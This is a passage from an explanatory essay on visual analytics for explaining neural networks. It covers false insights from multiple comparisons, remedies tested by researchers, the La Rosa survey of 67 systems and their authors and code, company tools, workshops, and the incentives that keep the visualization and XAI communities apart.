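The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of features. The credit data in the SUBPLEX study had 37 features, which form 37 × 36 / 2 = 666 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, testing them all at the 5% significance level would produce about 33 false findings on average.

An analyst exploring charts rarely runs a formal test, but each pattern she notices or passes over is a comparison that nobody counts. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied the consequences in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. They created artificial datasets whose true relationships they knew, asked people to explore them with a visual tool, and found that over 60% of the insights participants reported were false.

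This percentage depends on how many real relationships the data contain. Suppose people look at 100 possible relationships, notice 80% of the real ones and mistake 15% of the others for real. If 10 are real, they report 8 true insights and 13.5 false ones on average, so 63% are false. If 50 are real, they report 40 true and 7.5 false, so 16% are false. The experiment shows that false insights can be very common, but its percentage doesn't apply directly to a bank or a neural network.

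The risk of being misled by chance also depends on what the analyst claims. If the network gave lower scores to Monday applicants last year, it is accurate to report that, even if the pattern arose by chance. But a chance pattern can mislead an analyst into concluding that next year's Monday applicants will also get lower scores, or that the network uses the day of the week.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

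Held-out data protect against chance patterns. The bank could let the analyst explore half of the applications and then test her findings on the other half. In the example with 20 unrelated characteristics, each would have to pass a 5% test twice to produce a false finding, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%.

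With a complete record of her comparisons, the bank could correct for them without setting data aside. For her 20 comparisons, it could require each finding to pass a test at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which gives the same 5% overall. Zgraggen and colleagues tested both approaches on the insights from their experiment. An analysis that accounted for every visual comparison, including those that led to no insight, gave similar results to one that used a separate validation dataset.

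Both remedies make weak but real effects harder to confirm, because one leaves less data for each step and the other sets a stricter threshold. Setting that threshold also requires a record of every chart the user looked at and what she compared in it, which is difficult to keep in practice. GAM Changer logs every edit to a model, but a log of edits would not be enough.

Neither remedy helps with a faulty explanation method. If both methods miss the false zeros in one half of the applications, they will miss them in the other half too. Held-out data from the same source wouldn't reveal the illusion in BERT either, because another thousand web questions would again produce examples about money. Revealing it requires a different kind of text, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing hypotheses on several datasets.

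Intervening on the model can expose errors in both explanations and charts. If the analyst believes that a cluster of applicants have low scores because of their zeros, she can change the zeros and run the network again. The network always returns the same output for the same input, so chance plays no part in the result for these applicants. Lindsey and colleagues tested individual explanations this way by replacing "Texas" features with "California" features. These tests don't show whether people report fewer false insights when they can intervene. The closest evidence is the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who could change the inputs understood the model better.

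Reverse Mapping, the prototype by Nuthalapati and colleagues that checks a user's written conclusion, mainly addresses misread charts. The researchers describe three causes of misreading. People may look in the wrong place, for example by reading feature values from an axis when the colours show them. The chart may be unsuited to the question, or the conclusion may be too vague to test.

The prototype handles vague conclusions with a template. A language model classifies the user's statement as reading a value, comparing features or describing a correlation, then fills in the template's variables and conditions. If something is missing, the user chooses it from a menu. When the system adds a chart, it follows published guidelines on which charts suit which tasks. In one demonstration, a user concludes from a heatmap that the attributions of blood pressure and triglycerides are unrelated.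 The system plots them against each other in a scatterplot, which shows no pattern.

Linking a conclusion to its evidence makes errors easier to spot, but the evidence is still the same set of attributions. If SHAP misdescribed the model, the new chart will show the same mistake more clearly. A pattern that arose by chance in these patients will also appear in the new chart. The precise statement is still useful because the user could test it on other patients or by changing the model's inputs.

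Nuthalapati and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. Of the 25 online participants, 44% said they could interpret the insights from the original charts alone. In three further interviews, one person said typing a conclusion had prompted him to think critically about the data. But the system sometimes added charts whose connection to the conclusion was unclear, including a heatmap that confused a participant examining the attribution of age within a subgroup. All three interviewees thought users would need some knowledge of visualization and XAI, which limits the tool's value for the people most likely to misread a chart.

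## How much do the two communities work together?

Developers need to know about both explanation methods and charts to build a tool like Reverse Mapping. La Rosa and colleagues checked who wrote the 67 papers in their survey to see how often research teams combine the two kinds of expertise. They also recorded how old the models were, which explanation methods the systems used, and whether other researchers could run the software.

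### Who writes the papers

The 67 papers have 234 authors. La Rosa and colleagues judged each author's expertise in visual analytics, deep learning and XAI from their publications. They placed 170 authors (73%) in the visual analytics community and the rest in deep learning. Only 23 authors, about one in ten, counted as experts in XAI, although two papers on the subject were enough to qualify. Fewer than half of the papers had a deep learning author, and very few had an XAI expert.

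Most of the papers came from visualization venues, so most of their authors would be expected to come from visualization. The survey also covers only interactive systems, which strengthens this bias. If an XAI researcher and a visualization researcher design a clearer kind of saliency map and publish it at a machine learning conference with ordinary printed figures, the survey leaves them out. The counts therefore describe the teams behind interactive systems and don't show what share of XAI researchers have worked with visualization experts.

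The small number of XAI experts is still surprising, because every system in the survey explains a neural network. It also matters that few authors work in deep learning, because 57 of the 67 systems are for people who develop or train these networks. Some teams may have consulted such people without making them authors.

When experts from both fields do collaborate, they may divide the work instead of doing it together. Biagio La Rosa, the survey's first author, came from XAI, and he thanks a visual analytics group in the acknowledgements of his 2024 thesis for introducing him to a new field. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable AI*, he writes that outside collaborators develop the visual interface while he designs the underlying system and studies explanation methods.

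Splitting the work between visual analytics and explainable AI lets people do what they know best, but some problems involve both. Someone on the team has to know what the attributions mean and how the chart transforms them, for example when an average hides an interaction between features.

### Delays and older methods

La Rosa and colleagues also measured the delay between a model's first publication and that of a visual analytics system that explains it. The median delay was four years, and the middle half ranged from two to six. For transformers, the median was two years. By the survey's dating, BertViz came out in the same year as the models it displays, while two systems from 2020 explained recurrent networks introduced 23 years earlier.

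The longest delays reflect how long some models stay in use more than how slowly researchers respond. LSTMs date from 1997 but were still widely used around 2016. A team that published an LSTM system in 2018 would have a delay of 21 years, even if it had responded quickly to what people were using.

The short delay for transformers has the opposite problem: the first transformer dates from 2017 and the survey ends in about 2022, so no delay could be longer than five years. If researchers published one system for that first transformer every year from 2018 to 2028, the delays would run from 1 to 11 years, with a median of 6. A survey that stopped in 2022 would include only the delays from 1 to 5 years, with a median of 3. The share of the survey's 2021 papers that dealt with transformers, 42%, is better evidence that visual analytics was keeping up.

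The systems were further behind in their explanation methods. Only five included popular methods such as SHAP, Grad-CAM or LIME, and the others tended to use older ones such as plain gradients. Five is only one in eight of the 40 systems for feature attribution, which are a fairer comparison than all 67 because the popular methods named here are all attribution methods. La Rosa and colleagues add that papers written for XAI researchers often have only basic charts, so researchers in each field neglect the other's recent work.

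They say the choice of explanation method doesn't affect the quality of a visual analytics system, only how useful it is to deep learning experts. That seems too generous, because a system that clusters unfaithful attributions will show its users unfaithful groups, however good the charts are. But newer methods aren't always more faithful, and plain gradients passed the sanity checks.

### Can other researchers run the systems?

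Other researchers could get only the published paper for 42 of the 67 systems. Another two had an online demonstration, and 23 had public source code. Three members of the survey team tried the code and decided by majority vote whether each system was easy to use and extend, and whether its results were easy to reproduce.

They found 19 of the 23 systems easy to use, while the other four had too little documentation. Twelve were also easy to extend, and the What-If Tool and explAIner were the easiest because they work as plugins for existing software. Code usually works once developers release it, but a researcher could readily use only 19 of all 67 systems, or 28%.

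Some systems, including LSTMVis, Summit and BertViz, have public code, but CNNVis and DECE do not. An analyst at the bank might therefore have to rebuild DECE from its description to test a rule about a group of applicants, as the medical student in the DECE scenario tests a rule.

### Tools from companies

Counts of papers don't show which tools people use, and some of the best-known tools come from companies. Google's TensorBoard includes a graph visualizer that draws a network's operations and the connections between them, so an engineer can check that the network has the intended structure. A survey of explanation systems would have little reason to include the visualizer, because it doesn't explain what the network has learned. But TensorBoard gave researchers a way to reach people who were already training networks, and Spinner and colleagues built explAIner as an extension of it. TensorBoard's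 popularity doesn't show how many of its users open the graph visualizer or use it to find faults.

Facebook's ActiVis is closer to the systems in the survey. Users define subsets of the data, and ActiVis helps them find patterns in how a network responds to each one. La Rosa and colleagues consider it general enough for many fields. Pierre Andrews of Facebook presented it to machine learning researchers at ICML's *2017 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*, in a talk whose title described it as a tool for "industry-scale" models. The talk is evidence of contact between the fields, but not of how many Facebook engineers used ActiVis or what they fixed with it. ActiVis is missing from the survey's list of systems with public code, so outsiders can't easily test it.

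Companies have the users that university researchers often lack, but publish fewer details. In *Towards Visual Analytics for Explainable AI in Industrial Applications*, Kucher, Zohrevandi and Westin (2025) regret that the What-If Tool's developers don't describe the industrial models they tested, and suspect that confidentiality is the reason. Kucher and colleagues found few studies that combine visual analytics, XAI and industrial use. These mostly pair familiar charts, such as line plots and heatmaps, with existing explanation methods.

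*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser-based Google system that combines explanations of single predictions, analysis of whole datasets and counterfactuals. The paper's 11 authors include people who had worked on LSTMVis and the What-If Tool, and the first author of the later paper on the interpretability illusion in BERT. This team would be hard to assign to one community, which is a weakness of any count that tries to do so.

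### Where researchers meet

The first workshops took place at machine learning conferences. Martin Wattenberg and Chris Olah spoke at ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*, which ICML repeated in 2017. Polo Chau helped organize both workshops and co-wrote *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) with Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, a survey from which La Rosa and colleagues drew some of their papers. The organizers of NeurIPS's workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017) wrote that the practical usefulness of the new methods "still needs to be demonstrated".

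Visualization researchers held their own half-day workshop, VADL (2017), in October 2017 at IEEE VIS, the field's main annual conference. Its stated goal was to bring machine learning and visual analytics researchers together. Shixia Liu, who worked on CNNVis, organized it with Jason Yosinski, a machine learning researcher at Uber, and two others. They accepted demonstrations, unfinished work and papers published elsewhere, so people could take part without a new result.

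VISxAI (2018) followed a year later, also at IEEE VIS, and opened with a keynote by the XAI researcher Been Kim. It asks for "explainables", interactive articles that explain how AI techniques work. Examples on the VISxAI (2024) page include *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* and *What Have Language Models Learned?*. Such articles teach readers about a technique or present an experiment, but they are less useful to an engineer looking for a fault in her own model.

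The eighth VISxAI workshop was on 2 November 2025, according to IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2025), and IEEE VIS has scheduled the ninth for its 2026 conference in Boston. The organizers of the ninth work at Google DeepMind, Apple, IBM Research, MIT, Harvard and ETH Zürich, and three of them helped develop LSTMVis, Summit or explAIner. The 2025 conference also had a tutorial on visualization for XAI, according to IEEE VIS's *XAI Tutorial* (2025). In April 2026, IEEE PacificVis' *Vis meets AI* (2026) invited both communities to another workshop and offered to publish the accepted papers in a special issue of a visualization journal.

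Distill, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning, ran from 2016 to 2021 and is now on "indefinite hiatus". It published the articles on activation atlases and on how to read t-SNE plots. Distill (2021) attributes the hiatus partly to burnout among its volunteer editors, who had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. The editors also had to mentor authors and then decide whether to reject their articles, and critics objected when the editors published their own work. The editors advised authors to publish on their own websites or submit to venues such as VISxAI.

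Two research seminars brought smaller groups together for several days. One was Dagstuhl seminar 22191 on visual text analytics, held in Germany in 2022, where experts in visualization, language processing and machine learning worked on seven topics. *WG: Model Explainability and Interpretability* (Keim, 2022) is the report from the working group on explanation.

Shonan meeting 166, held in Japan in February 2023, was entirely about visualization for XAI. *Visualization for XAI (Explainable AI)* (Hong, Keim and Fujishiro, 2023) lists 13 participants. Most came from visualization, but they included Klaus-Robert Müller, a machine learning researcher who works on explanation methods. The organizers hoped the meeting would lead to joint papers and joint funding applications.

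One Shonan group said a project should combine three kinds of expert. For the bank, a credit analyst would explain the data and the problem, a machine learning expert would choose and train the model, and a visualization expert would design ways to inspect it. The group expected trouble because the three use different technical terms and first have to learn to trust one another. It also proposed measuring how errors grow as data pass through processing, modelling and display, and designing evaluations that test both faithfulness and human understanding. It isn't clear how many joint projects followed.

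### The four proposed steps

La Rosa and colleagues suggest four steps for bringing the fields closer: more awareness of each other's work, more collaboration, closer alignment of models and methods, and shared software interfaces. They expect each step to make the next one easier.

Awareness has probably grown among visualization researchers, who had VISxAI, the tutorial and the PacificVis workshop in 2025 and 2026. But all three were held at visualization conferences, so an XAI researcher who attends only machine learning conferences may never hear of them. The organizers of TopoInVis Connect, a new workshop at the 2026 conference, see a similar problem among researchers who use topology. They write that advances in visualization, machine learning and related fields "often evolve in parallel", with little lasting contact between the communities.

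La Rosa and colleagues use "collaboration" to mean that teams should include experts from all the fields at every stage of a system's design. No newer count of authors seems to be available to compare with theirs. Mixed groups organize the VISxAI workshop and developed LIT, but LIT is older than the survey, and organizing a workshop is different from building a system. Progress toward this kind of collaboration is therefore uncertain.

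For the two communities to align, visual analytics researchers should adopt new models and explanation methods sooner. XALIGN uses SHAP and LIME, and SAInT uses LIME. These methods are popular, but they were about nine years old when the two tools used them. Anthropic's attribution graphs had no such delay because the company's researchers developed the method and the interface together.

Access to models may now be a greater obstacle than awareness. A second group at the Shonan meeting pointed out that outsiders couldn't see ChatGPT's internal states and would have to study it through its inputs and outputs. Visualization researchers at universities can analyse models with public weights, but they need a company's cooperation to see inside a closed one.

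Shared software would spare developers a lot of repeated work. La Rosa and colleagues found that users who want to load their own model into a visual analytics system must often follow instructions written only for that system. Connecting each of 6 kinds of model separately to each of 10 visual systems would take 6 × 10 = 60 adapters. With a common interface, each kind of model and each system would need only one, for a total of 6 + 10 = 16.

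LIT had some of this in 2020. It accepts models from any machine learning framework, and developers can extend it through a common programming interface. But it was made for language models, so it would not have suited the bank's loan network. The *circuit-tracer* library and Neuronpedia later gave researchers shared software for attribution graphs. Each of these covers one kind of model or explanation, and *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* still called for a common format in 2026. No general standard seems to connect machine learning frameworks with visualization libraries.

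### What each field rewards

Researchers also need a reason to take these steps. The survey suggests that they focus on what their own field considers new. Most of the 67 systems have a custom or novel chart, while few have a recent explanation method. Among the 22 systems for learned features, only Summit combined a new visual design with a new kind of complex analysis. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that designers may not want to confront users with two unfamiliar things at once. Authors may also find that one new contribution is enough for a paper. The survey can't confirm either explanation because it examined the systems and not their authors' motives.

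The bank might not need anything new from either field. A plain scatterplot of SHAP values, connected to the bank's records and its current model, could be enough to reveal the false zeros. This work would be hard to publish because the chart is too ordinary for visualization research and the method is too old for XAI research. Kucher and colleagues cite studies suggesting that business analysts prefer simple, familiar charts, so the problem probably isn't limited to banks.

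The editors of Distill had tried to change these rewards by publishing interactive articles in a journal, hoping that universities would then give authors credit for them. By 2021 they no longer believed this. In their experience, journal publication made little difference, because open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared and conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. They thought the main obstacle was the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that such articles require. This is their impression from five years of publishing such articles, not a measurement.

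Some visualization researchers may also be wary of working too closely with AI. In a talk abstract in *Keynote Speakers* (2026), a speaker at ICGI, a conference on graphics and interaction, warns against accepting a future in which visualization mainly inspects models and explains their outputs. The speaker fears that the field would lose its "intellectual independence" and real-world relevance, and wants it to return to studying decision making.

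Maintaining a system brings even less credit than a familiar chart. Of the 23 systems with public code, 11 use PyTorch and 4 use TensorFlow. Someone has to update these systems when the frameworks change, but an update rarely leads to a new paper, and the student who wrote the code may have left the university. A company can pay engineers to do this for as long as it needs the tool. Tenney and colleagues described LIT as under active development in 2020, but a company can also lose interest. The code of *circuit-tracer* is public, so people outside Anthropic can maintain it if they have the time.

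La Rosa and colleagues tested the code only once, around 2022. Repeating the test on the 19 systems they found easy to use would show how many still run and who has maintained them.
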